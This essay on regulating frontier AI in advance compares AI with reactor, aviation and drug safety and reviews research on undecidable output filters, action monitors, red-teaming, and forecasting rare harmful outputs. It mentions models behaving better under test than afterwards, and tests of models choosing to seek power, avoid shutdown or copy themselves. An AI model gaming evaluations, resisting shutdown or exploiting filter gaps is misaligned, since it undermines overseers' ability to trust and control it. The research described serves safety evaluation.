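On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. For more than two hours the operators did not realise they were losing coolant. They cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted.

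The assessment behind the Three Mile Island plant's licence had not covered the accident that happened there. Applicants had to analyse only accidents with a single failure, and this one involved several. Officials also concentrated on equipment that the plant's owner had labelled "safety-related". The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the relief valve did not have this label because a second valve behind it could block the pipe, and that the second valve did not have it because the relief valve was in front.

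WASH-1400 did better, identifying small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of meltdowns. In *Supplemental View*, Thomas Pigford, a member of the President's Commission, stressed that engineers had analysed and predicted this type of accident before 1979. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had wrongly cut off emergency water, as operators later did at Three Mile Island. A government inspector spent about five months trying to interest his superiors in the problem, and met two of the agency's commissioners a week before the Three Mile Island accident.

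The assessment for the Fukushima plant in Japan underestimated the size of a tsunami. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had prepared for one of about 6 metres, but on 11 March 2011 an earthquake sent one of about 14 metres over the site. The water disabled all but one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators, and three reactors melted down. The generators were meant to back each other up, like the two pumps in the example, and the tsunami was the shared cause of their failure. In 2008 the company's engineers had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres if a large earthquake struck off that part of the coast. Managers doubted the assumption about the earthquake and asked for more research instead of building a higher wall. In 2012 a Japanese parliamentary commission concluded that the company and its regulators had known for years that a tsunami reaching the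 level of the site could cut off all power.

Boeing misjudged how pilots would respond to a malfunction in the 737 MAX. It had added software, called MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In its hazard assessment, Boeing considered that MCAS might activate when it should not, but rated this as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without reproducing the faulty sensor, which would also have set off several other alarms. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

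Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that without a correction the aircraft might have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. That was high enough to justify grounding the fleet, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash followed.

Someone had described the danger before each of these accidents, so none of them is a good example of unawareness, in which nobody has thought of the outcome. The owner of Three Mile Island left two valves off a list, Tokyo Electric doubted a high estimate, and Boeing misjudged how pilots would react. A longer list would not have helped much if the people using it had treated the new entries the same way.

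But analysts have also missed whole categories of accident. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while checking for air leaks with a candle, and the flames damaged the cables of many safety systems. WASH-1400, by then nearly complete, analysed the danger of such fires only briefly. The fire led analysts to develop detailed models of how fires spread through a plant, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016). Until about 1990, most assessments also assumed that the reactor was running at full power. A French study then found that, under some conditions, core damage could be about as likely when a reactor was shut down or running at low power as at full power.

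### Predicted and observed meltdowns

There have now been enough meltdowns to roughly check the predictions. Siu and colleagues, who work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, give both the predicted and the observed figures.

| Estimate | Core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| WASH-1400's prediction, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Average prediction for 61 US reactors, mostly since 2008 | 1 in 20,000 |
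| US record: one accident in 3,840 reactor-years | 1 in 3,840 |
| World record: six damaged reactors in 15,400 reactor-years | about 1 in 2,600 |

The two predictions agree largely by coincidence. WASH-1400 did not calculate the contribution of fires, floods or earthquakes, which the later assessments include, and owners have made their plants safer since 1975.

Meltdowns have been between five and eight times as common as predicted. The American record alone does not prove the predictions wrong, because Three Mile Island could have been bad luck. At the predicted rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 3,840 reactor-years is about 17%. The worldwide record is harder to attribute to bad luck. Even if the three reactors at Fukushima count as one accident, there have been four accidents in 15,400 reactor-years, and the chance of four or more at the predicted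 rate is below 1%.

Siu and colleagues object that the world figure treats all reactors as identical. American estimates were never meant to apply to the Soviet design at Chernobyl, and even within the United States the predicted rates for individual plants differ by more than a factor of ten. Plants also change after accidents, so past rates may be too high for the present. These are good reasons not to apply the world figure to a particular plant. But they also make the predictions very hard to disprove, because a defender can always argue that a plant that melted down was different from the others.

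In 1979 the American power industry's research institute argued, in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, that WASH-1400 was probably too pessimistic and, if too optimistic, was off by a factor of less than four. The American record now suggests that it was too optimistic by a factor of about five, although with only one accident the true factor could be well below four. Siu and colleagues calculate that the record is compatible with any accident rate from about one in 100,000 to one in 1,250.

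Published margins of error usually cover only uncertainty about the numbers in the model, such as how often a valve sticks. Analysts typically do not estimate the effect of sequences of events they may have left out.

Predictions for individual parts have held up better. The Commission compared the component failure rates used in earlier assessments with those observed in operating plants and found them generally consistent. This check is possible because there are thousands of similar pumps and valves, and they fail often enough for the failures to be counted. Predictions for a whole plant are harder to check, and predictions of the number of people harmed are harder still.

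### Beliefs that nobody thought to doubt

The sociologist John Downer argues that some accidents would happen even if everyone did their job well. His main example, in *"737-Cabriolet"* (2011), is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its roof at 24,000 feet over Hawaii in April 1988. A flight attendant fell to her death, but the pilots landed the plane.

Boeing had expected metal fatigue and designed for it. Its engineers believed that a crack in the fuselage would grow slowly until it met a reinforcing strip, where the skin would flap open and let the air out safely. They had tested this, and the FAA had accepted it. But the aircraft was 19 years old and had made almost 90,000 flights in warm, salty air. The glue between the panels had failed, and many tiny cracks had formed around the rivets. These joined and ran past the reinforcing strips.

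Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a reasonable but false belief among engineers. More testing of the same kind would not have exposed the error, because the engineers designed the tests with the same beliefs. They tested a new fuselage because they did not think the age of the glue would matter. A test can't reproduce every feature of the real world, so engineers need a theory of what causes failures to decide which features to include.

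One can object that Downer's argument excuses too much, because Boeing had warned airlines about failing glue in its older 737s, and American accident investigators blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for missing the damage. Downer replies that investigators can nearly always find a warning after an accident, because they know which of thousands of minor reports turned out to be important. His argument is stronger for the belief about the reinforcing strips, which Boeing and the FAA both held, than for the accident itself, which a careful inspection might have prevented.

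In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argues that tests and calculations alone cannot explain why flying is so safe, and he credits mainly experience. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly them for millions of hours, and investigators study every crash, so engineers tend to correct a false belief about a design after it first causes trouble. Downer is much less confident about nuclear reactors, because they are fewer and more varied, and have had too few accidents to learn from.

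### Why reactors and aircraft are still easier to assess

Defenders of premise 2 can accept all these failures and still maintain that a frontier model is much harder to assess. Physics limits what a reactor can do. It cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its fuel contains too little of the right kind of uranium, and it cannot release much radioactivity unless the fuel melts. Such limits help even when the analysts have missed something. The designers of Three Mile Island had not foreseen the sequence of events in the accident there, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactivity inside. According to figures Siu and colleagues collected, the plant released less than one terabecquerel (a trillion atomic decays per second) of radioactive iodine, while Fukushima released about 130,000.

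Engineers also know roughly how people will use their products. A reactor stays in one place and does one job, and an airline pilot flies between known airports within known limits on speed and altitude. People use a general-purpose AI model for tasks its developers did not plan for. Reactor and airliner designs also change slowly. The first 737 flew in 1967, and much of what engineers learned from it still applied half a century later. AI developers may release several new models in a year, and experience with one does not always apply to the next.

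These advantages are greatest for old designs in familiar conditions. The tsunami at Fukushima was outside the conditions that the plant's owner had prepared for, and the software that brought down the two 737 MAX aircraft was one of the few new things about them. AI developers also have an advantage over reactor engineers, because they can run a huge number of tests on identical copies of a model. No two reactors are quite alike, and engineers can't test a thousand of them to the point of meltdown.

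### Approving a model like a drug or an aircraft

Several politicians and AI executives have suggested that governments should approve frontier models before release, as they do medicines. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Because the regulator can refuse, companies test more than they otherwise would.

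Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI at present. A drug is a particular molecule, so the evidence from thousands of patients is all about the same thing. Developers and customers can change a model by training it further or connecting it to new software, and it is unclear when the result is a new product that needs new tests. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anybody, but thieves might copy an unreleased model and use it. Regulators can also detect a clinical trial more easily than they can detect a company training a model or secretly using one.

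The tests are less informative as well. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave, but they mostly try what they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that American regulators used before the financial crisis of 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than afterwards. Doctors have an established set of warning signs for drugs, such as raised liver enzymes, but there is no equivalent for an AI catastrophe.

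Only some of these objections concern the missing list. Even with a perfect list, regulators would still struggle to decide what counts as a new model or to catch a company that hides one. Carpenter and Ezell do not think that approval regulation for AI is impossible, but they emphasise how long the drug system took to develop. The American drug law of 1906 let officials remove dangerous medicines from sale but not block new ones. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking a liquid medicine that contained a poisonous solvent. The company that sold it had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before sale, but it did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962.

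*Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic and bases its proposal on aircraft certification. Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of aircraft, it and the FAA agree on a list of requirements and a test for each. Similarly, an AI company would need permission to start training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would write requirements for that model, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met them. The company could release the model only after it passed, and the regulator could order a recall if new dangers appeared.

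One advantage of the proposal is that the list can change with each model, so nobody has to write a permanent one. But according to the proposal itself, the list would be hard to make comprehensive, and the company might struggle to design an experiment that demonstrates each requirement. Butler and Finelli's result suggests that the second problem is serious, because a feasible number of tests may not be enough to show that a model meets a requirement to almost never do something.

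*Certified Safe* also relies heavily on the FAA's record, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in 737 MAX crashes, and a mid-air collision over Washington killed another 67 in January 2025. Flying is still remarkably safe, but the FAA certified the 737 MAX through the kind of process that the proposal would copy.

### Kind or degree

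Engineered systems and frontier models differ mostly in degree. Reactor analysts have also overlooked shared causes of failure, misjudged how people would behave and left out whole categories of accident. They have fewer surprises than AI developers because reactor designs change less and analysts have studied them for longer.

The closest thing to a difference in kind between reactors and language models is that every large release from a reactor requires the core to melt. An engineer can therefore guard against a melted core without knowing what will cause it. Nobody has found a comparable event inside a language model. The same calculation produces recipes for soup and for poison, and a harmful answer can occur without any malfunction. An analyst who wants to work backwards has to start from one of the many possible harms in the outside world.

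Drug regulators, however, manage without any equivalent of a reactor's melted core. A medicine can injure the liver, the heart, the nerves or an unborn child, and no single event comes before all of these injuries. Regulators in all three industries also started without a complete list. The United States had licensed dozens of reactors before anyone published a serious estimate of how often they would melt down, and aviation regulators simply assumed how many catastrophic failures an aircraft could have. Premise 2 is largely true of pumps, valves and common side effects but much less true of whole reactors and aircraft, which regulators wrote rules for anyway.

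## What it means that a model's outputs cannot be listed

Premise 3 of the argument is that frontier models, unlike engineered systems, do not come with a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. People who accept it often point out, correctly, that nobody can list what a model might produce. This can mean that there are too many outputs to write down, that no algorithm can separate the permitted outputs from the forbidden ones, or that the same output can be harmless in one person's hands and harmful in another's. Each of these creates a different problem for a regulator.

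### Too many texts to write down

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 options for each token in a text, so there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words). A computer that had read a trillion texts a second since the Big Bang would have read fewer than 10^30. Most of the possible texts are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^1000 made sense, that would leave 10^4000 that did.

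A regulator can write a rule without reading any of a model's outputs, because a rule is a test that someone applies to a case. A speed limit covers journeys that nobody has made yet. A pocket calculator that adds two numbers of up to eight digits can do 10^16 different sums, which would take more than 300 million years to go through at one a second. The rule that the result must equal the two numbers added together covers all of them. Anyone can check a result by subtracting one of the numbers from it and seeing whether the other is left.

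Proving in advance that a product will never break a rule is harder than checking whether a particular output breaks it. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. Intel's tests before sale had missed the fault, which the company estimated affected about one in nine billion random divisions. The rule for division was clear, though, and customers could confirm a wrong answer by multiplying. Intel set aside $475 million, largely to replace the chips. A regulator can likewise write a rule for outputs nobody has seen and enforce it when violations turn up, even if the developer cannot prove that there will be none.

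In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib accepts that people cannot specify or predict the outputs of modern AI systems in advance. He concludes that safety laws should evaluate the outputs that systems produce and attach legal consequences to dangerous ones before they can cause large-scale harm. Howell starts from much the same fact but is far more doubtful about regulating in advance.

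Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that no system can be both AI and safety-critical. In Yao's account, engineers of safety-critical systems rely on an exhaustive list of the ways a system can fail. But people use machine learning for tasks where they cannot list all the rules of correct behaviour, and a developer who cannot list the rules also cannot supply a complete set of examples to teach them.

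This argument conflates several different lists. A child can check whether a program has labelled a photograph of a cat correctly, even though nobody can write out the rules for recognising one. Yao's account of engineering is also too strict, since the 1975 reactor study acknowledged that it could not prove its list of accidents complete. The conclusion concerns perfect safety, and one option Yao leaves open is to accept some risk that nobody can eliminate, as regulators of reactors and medicines already do.

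### When a perfect filter is impossible

Some rules are hard to apply even to a single output. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) works out when a computer program could apply a rule without mistakes. The paper considers a filter that reads a user's prompt and the model's answer, then blocks or passes the answer. A policy is the set of texts that the filter should block. A perfect filter blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, a filter that blocks everything lets nothing forbidden through, but it makes the model useless.

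Computer scientists call a question decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. Amer and colleagues proved that if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when the question "is this text forbidden?" is decidable.

Half of the proof is simple. If an algorithm can decide whether a text is forbidden, a programmer can build the filter around that algorithm.

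For the other half, suppose that someone has a perfect filter and wants to check whether a particular text is forbidden. The filter only has to be right about answers the model could give to a given prompt, so the person first needs a prompt that can produce the text. They try every combination of prompt and random choices until the model produces it. This search may take an extremely long time, but it eventually ends because the model can produce every text. The person then gives the prompt and the text to the filter, which determines whether the text is forbidden. Together, the search and the filter form an algorithm that works for every text, so if no such algorithm can exist, a perfect filter cannot exist either.

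A ban on particular phrases is decidable, which means a program can check any text for them and always finish. A short program can recognise every text that contains a banned phrase, although there are infinitely many such texts. The ban can also take some account of context, for example by forbidding a drug's name unless the words "for adults" come straight after it.

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it breaks a ban on programs that would do something harmful. Suppose an AI model writes computer programs, and the policy forbids any program that would unlock the office safe if run. For any program, one can write a longer program that simulates it and unlocks the safe if and only if the simulation stops. An algorithm that always recognised safe-unlocking programs could therefore tell whether any program will eventually stop or run forever, which Alan Turing proved in 1936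 that no algorithm can do.

Amer and colleagues show that any policy that judges programs purely by their actions is also undecidable, as long as it permits some programs and forbids others. A ban on false statements is undecidable if it covers all of arithmetic, because Kurt Gödel's work of 1931 implies that no machine can list every true statement of arithmetic without including any false ones. The ban becomes decidable if it covers only arithmetic statements that use addition alone, so a modest change in what a policy covers can make perfect enforcement possible.

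If a policy is undecidable, every filter for such a model makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, a programmer could correct them with a list of exceptions and get the perfect filter that the theorem rules out. So a filter that never lets a forbidden text through must block infinitely many permitted ones.

Amer and colleagues conclude that inspecting outputs cannot exactly enforce a rule that a system must never output X if X depends on the meaning or effect of a text. They recommend that the rule instead state what error rate it tolerates, under what conditions of use and against what kind of attacker, and who will review the mistakes. They also warn that blocking more is not always safer. A filter that blocked every answer containing a dose would stop all the dangerous ones, but it would also keep the correct dose from a parent with a feverish child.

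In 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, reached the related result that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. He concluded that developers must keep searching for weaknesses and updating their defences.

### Why a violation is easier to prove than compliance

Before anyone uses a system, a regulator may also want evidence that it will comply. Pérez-Acle (2026) examines the limits of such evidence in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. In the paper's scenario, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code which may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and must support each verdict with evidence a machine can check in finite time.

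Suppose a program must never open the safe. A record of its first 500 steps can prove that it has broken this rule, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. But if the safe is still shut, the record can't prove that the program won't open it at step 501. The gatekeeper can still clear many programs by reading them, such as any that contain no instruction for opening the safe. But Pérez-Acle proves that no rulebook can clear all the safe programs without also clearing a dangerous one. Any rulebook that clears only safe programs, however long it is, leaves out infinitely many others that are safe, including one about as long as the rulebook's own code for checking evidence.

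One of his examples is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in the eighteenth century that there is no such number. Mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10^18, but nobody had proved the conjecture when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Nobody could therefore certify that the program was safe, even though its code is short and easy to follow. It passed every test, up to a million steps. He also tested a program based on the false conjecture that every square number is below one million, and caught it at step 1,001.

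Other duties are harder to check because a finite record may prove neither compliance nor a violation. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. If the two versions of the report match so far, they may still differ later. If one is longer so far, the program may just be slower at producing the other. A duty to answer every customer eventually raises the same problem. A customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer, and a program that has answered everyone so far may ignore the next person.

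Pérez-Acle then measured how often these difficulties arise in programs not designed to cause them. He generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested each by running it for a limited number of steps. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and at every length at least half of the unsafe programs opened the safe within six steps. Among the longest programs, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a test of 16 steps missed 2.9% and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any length.

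That perfect score deserves some caution. Pérez-Acle left out programs whose true status he could not establish, and these are more likely to include programs that would open the safe only after a very long run. Random instructions are also little like what a capable AI model would write, or what a criminal would ask it for. He himself concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical".

Longer tests did not remove all the errors for the secrecy rule. Tests of 4,096 steps still wrongly failed between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. The programs that wrongly failed published the same endless report at different speeds, so the two versions never matched when the test stopped.

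Rule writers can make compliance easier to prove by wording rules carefully. No finite record can establish that a program will never damage a file. But if the rule requires the program to make a log entry before it changes any file, the entry proves compliance, whatever the program does later. This rule gives weaker protection, because a program can make the entry and then damage the file.

### What the theorems do not rule out

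Neither theorem gives an average error rate. A filter might make infinitely many mistakes that no user ever sees, because they all occur on texts longer than a million words. Amer and colleagues show that, for any policy and any pattern of use, some filter never passes a forbidden text and wrongly blocks fewer than, say, one in a million outputs. This filter uses a finite collection of texts that covers nearly everything the model produces in practice. It passes the permitted texts in the collection and blocks everything else. The proof shows only that such a filter exists, and for an undecidable policy there is no general method of building it.

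A low average error rate is also little reassurance when someone is looking for the errors. Amer and colleagues calculate a minimum expected loss by multiplying the chance that an attacker is using the model, the chance that the attacker obtains a forbidden output, and the smallest loss that would follow. If attackers account for one use in 10,000, one attack in 100 succeeds, and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $1 per use, however well the filter works for everyone else. At a million uses a day, that is at least $1 million a day. The same calculation applies to decidable policies, so the result depends on how good the filter is, not on whether a perfect one is possible.

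Real models also stop at some maximum length, so they do not meet the requirement in Amer and colleagues' theorem that a model can produce every finite text. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a table that marked each of the roughly 10^5000 texts as permitted or forbidden would be a perfect filter. Nobody could build that table, and Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) showed, under assumptions from cryptography, that there may be no efficient filter even where a perfect one exists.

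Time limits have a similar effect on Pérez-Acle's problem. If programs may run for only an hour, a gatekeeper can find out what each one does by running it for that long. But a gatekeeper who is always right must take roughly the whole hour to check some programs. Without a time limit, a program on a real computer must eventually repeat itself, because the computer's memory is finite. Even with only 300 bits of memory, though, it could first pass through about 10^90 different states, which is more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

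An operator who can block a program's actions does not need to predict them. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. For example, if an AI agent may not pay anyone more than $500 without a person's approval, the payment software only has to compare each amount with 500. A ban on misleading emails is different because whether an email breaks the rule depends on its text, and a person or program still has to judge what that text means.

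Turing's theorem does not make it impossible to write rules for AI in advance, because it applies to all software, and ordinary software has been regulated for decades. Aviation regulators, for example, require evidence about the particular program that will fly an aircraft, so they do not need an algorithm that can judge every possible program. The Linux operating system has a verifier for small programs that users want to run inside its core, which admits only those it can prove safe and therefore rejects some harmless ones.

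### The same answer for a man and a toddler

A filter for medicine doses has a simpler problem than undecidability, which requires infinitely many possible texts. This problem can arise with only two conversations. The man with a headache and the toddler's parent, from the earlier example, could ask a chatbot the same question in the same words and get the same adult dose. A filter that has only the text must either block the answer for both, including the man who could use it, or let an adult dose through for the toddler. A better algorithm would not help, because the patient's age is not in the text.

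Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much such facts matter. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users who were more or less vulnerable, for example because of debt, illness or isolation. A fourth AI model then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for one of the imaginary users. The same answers that scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users.

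In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could close this gap by telling the chatbot more about their situation. They added up to five personal facts to each question, using either the facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention or those that the professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither set closed the gap completely.

These figures are an AI model's ratings, not measures of actual harm such as injuries or lost savings, and Kempermann and colleagues did not systematically check them against human experts' ratings. They are somewhat reassured that the pattern was the same for all three models tested and both subjects. But the same AI model rated every answer, and it would produce that pattern if it gave lower ratings whenever the user was described as vulnerable. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that safety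 depends on the user than that the drop is exactly two points.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), which updates the 2025 paper on predictive and generative AI, explains why this problem is worse for general-purpose models. The developer of a program that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan can set aside some old loans, have the program predict their outcomes, and count the errors. Another evaluator can repeat the test, and later applicants will supply the same sort of information. A general-purpose model has no comparable set of known outcomes to test against. One customer may use it to screen job applicants, another to draft contracts and a third to write children's stories, and a mistake has different consequences in each case.

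Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators can identify concrete harms only by considering a model together with its application. They therefore criticise SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. In their view, assessing the model alone leaves out the users, the surrounding software and the organisations that decide how to use it.

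They want most rules to govern particular uses and their consequences, such as discrimination in lending, where regulators can build on existing law. But they do not conclude that regulators should wait for harm. They would accept rules about the technology itself if rules about its use were impractical, the risk was severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Such rules might cover help with making biological weapons, where acting afterwards could be too late. They might also cover sexual images of real people made without their consent. These images are harmful in almost any setting, so a rule can reasonably target the output itself, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that existing filters are not fully effective.

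Context also matters for older products. A chemist cannot tell from a tablet who will swallow it, yet American law has required child-resistant packaging for many medicines since the 1970s. A rule could similarly require chatbots to ask the patient's age before recommending a dose, and an inspector could check conversations for the question. Some parents would ignore the question or answer carelessly, but the rule would probably prevent some overdoses.

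### What premise 3 still needs

Someone can write the rule about the patient's age without listing the chatbot's possible answers, having an algorithm that recognises every dangerous one, or knowing who will ask, though they do have to anticipate overdoses. The argument against writing rules in advance therefore cannot rest on the number of possible outputs or on undecidability.

Because harm depends on context, a regulator often cannot tell from a text whether anyone will be hurt. This gives the argument more support, because it concerns outcomes, as premise 1 does. But a regulator may still know that some conversations will end in an overdose, and may be able to find out roughly how many, without knowing which ones. The argument needs the stronger claim that people use frontier models in such varied and changing ways that nobody can name the important kinds of harm in time to write a rule,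 or estimate how often they will happen. No theorem about texts or programs can establish that claim, because it depends on what people can learn about how others use the models.

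## What can be estimated without a list

A pharmacist can estimate how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers about medicine doses without reading everything it might write. Suppose a developer picks 10,000 conversations about doses at random, and the pharmacist finds a dangerous answer in 20 of them. The best estimate of the failure rate is 0.2%. The sample may contain unusually few or many failures by chance, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12% to 0.31%.

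The number of texts the model could have written does not affect this calculation. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in the United States as in Denmark. The estimate's accuracy depends on how many conversations the pharmacist reads, whether the developer picked them fairly, and whether the pharmacist can tell a dangerous answer from a safe one.

### After a clean test

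A test that finds no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate, though it does not prove that the rate is zero. If the model fails at rate p, the chance that n independent conversations are all safe is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np reaches about 3. After n conversations without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

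After 10,000 conversations without a dangerous answer, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A chatbot that failed at that rate would give 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion conversations. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the tester would need about three billion conversations without a failure.

Butler and Finelli showed that the same arithmetic makes it impractical to test aviation software, but trials of a popular AI model accumulate much faster. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that people send deployed models billions of queries a day, so three billion uses may take only a day or two. But a failure in real use could hurt someone. Before release, a developer could run many copies of the model at once. At a cent per answer, three billion answers would cost $30 million. Checking them would be harder. A pharmacist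 who read one a minute without sleeping would need about 5,700 years, so another program would have to do most of the reading.

### The chance of a new kind of harm

Samples also contain some information about harms that nobody has listed. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a type not seen before. The Good-Turing method divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

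Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports of people harmed by chatbots and sorts them into kinds, such as overdoses and frauds. If twelve of the kinds appear only once, the chance that the next report will be of a new kind is about 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. The estimate comes from treating each report in turn as the last to arrive. Twelve of the 1,000 would have been of a kind not found among the other 999.

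The regulator can make this estimate without an old list of hazards to compare with the reports. But the result depends on how finely the regulator sorts the reports. Filing overdoses separately for each drug would create more kinds that appear only once, which would raise the estimate. Like a comparison with old lists, the method can't predict how bad the next surprise will be, and it leaves out any harm that nobody noticed or connected with a chatbot.

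### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. Because a model samples its answers, every query has some probability of producing a dangerous answer. They call this the query's elicitation probability. Queries with a one-in-a-thousand and a one-in-a-million chance will probably both look harmless after a single try, but the difference between them is useful evidence for predicting rare failures.

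The more queries people send, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that this increase follows a regular pattern, which they modelled with extreme value theory. Engineers use the same branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst of n queries, the model is

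log(1/p) = C / n^k

where the tester chooses C and k to fit the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 10^−6 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and in this model it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. For the worst of 10,000 queries, the exponent would be about 2.7, which is a chance of about 1 in 460. For the worst of 100,000, the chance would be about 1 in 60.

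To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small sets of these queries to forecast the worst query in much larger sets. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of set sizes, including tests with only 100 queries, 72% were that close. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed badly. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

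Most of these experiments counted only one exact sentence as the dangerous answer, although a model could word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues counted any answer containing a key word. They correctly predicted, in 75% of cases, whether the worst query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

They also tried the method on misaligned behaviour by asking a model multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, while varying the background instructions that a business customer might give it. On questions where no instructions in the test had made the model favour the bad option, the forecasts of that option's highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, a modest improvement over the simpler method's 18.

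The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Forecasting a billion uses from a test of 1,000 queries would mean covering a million times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue that far, but checking this would require billions of test queries.

### Making rare answers common

Measuring the elicitation probability of even one query can take many samples. A tester who asks the same question 500 times will usually miss an answer that appears once in 10,000 tries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number of samples needed by using importance sampling. They altered a model's internal calculations so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered model, and corrected the estimate for the change.

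Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers half the time, and each one is 5,000 times as likely as it would be from the original model. In 500 samples, the tester finds 250 harmful answers and counts each as 1/5,000 of an answer. The total is 0.05 harmful answers in 500, so the estimated rate for the original model is one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues tested five fairly small models whose weights anyone can download, using 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Importance sampling gave similar estimates to ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could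 estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The wording of a request greatly affected the chance that a model would answer it. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. They estimated that Llama had about a one in 8 million chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. One rewording with almost the same meaning raised the chance to 28%. The lower figure is uncertain because the 10,000 ordinary samples used as a check were too few to confirm such a small probability. But even if the true chance were a hundred times higher, a tester who tried only the original wording would still be badly misled.

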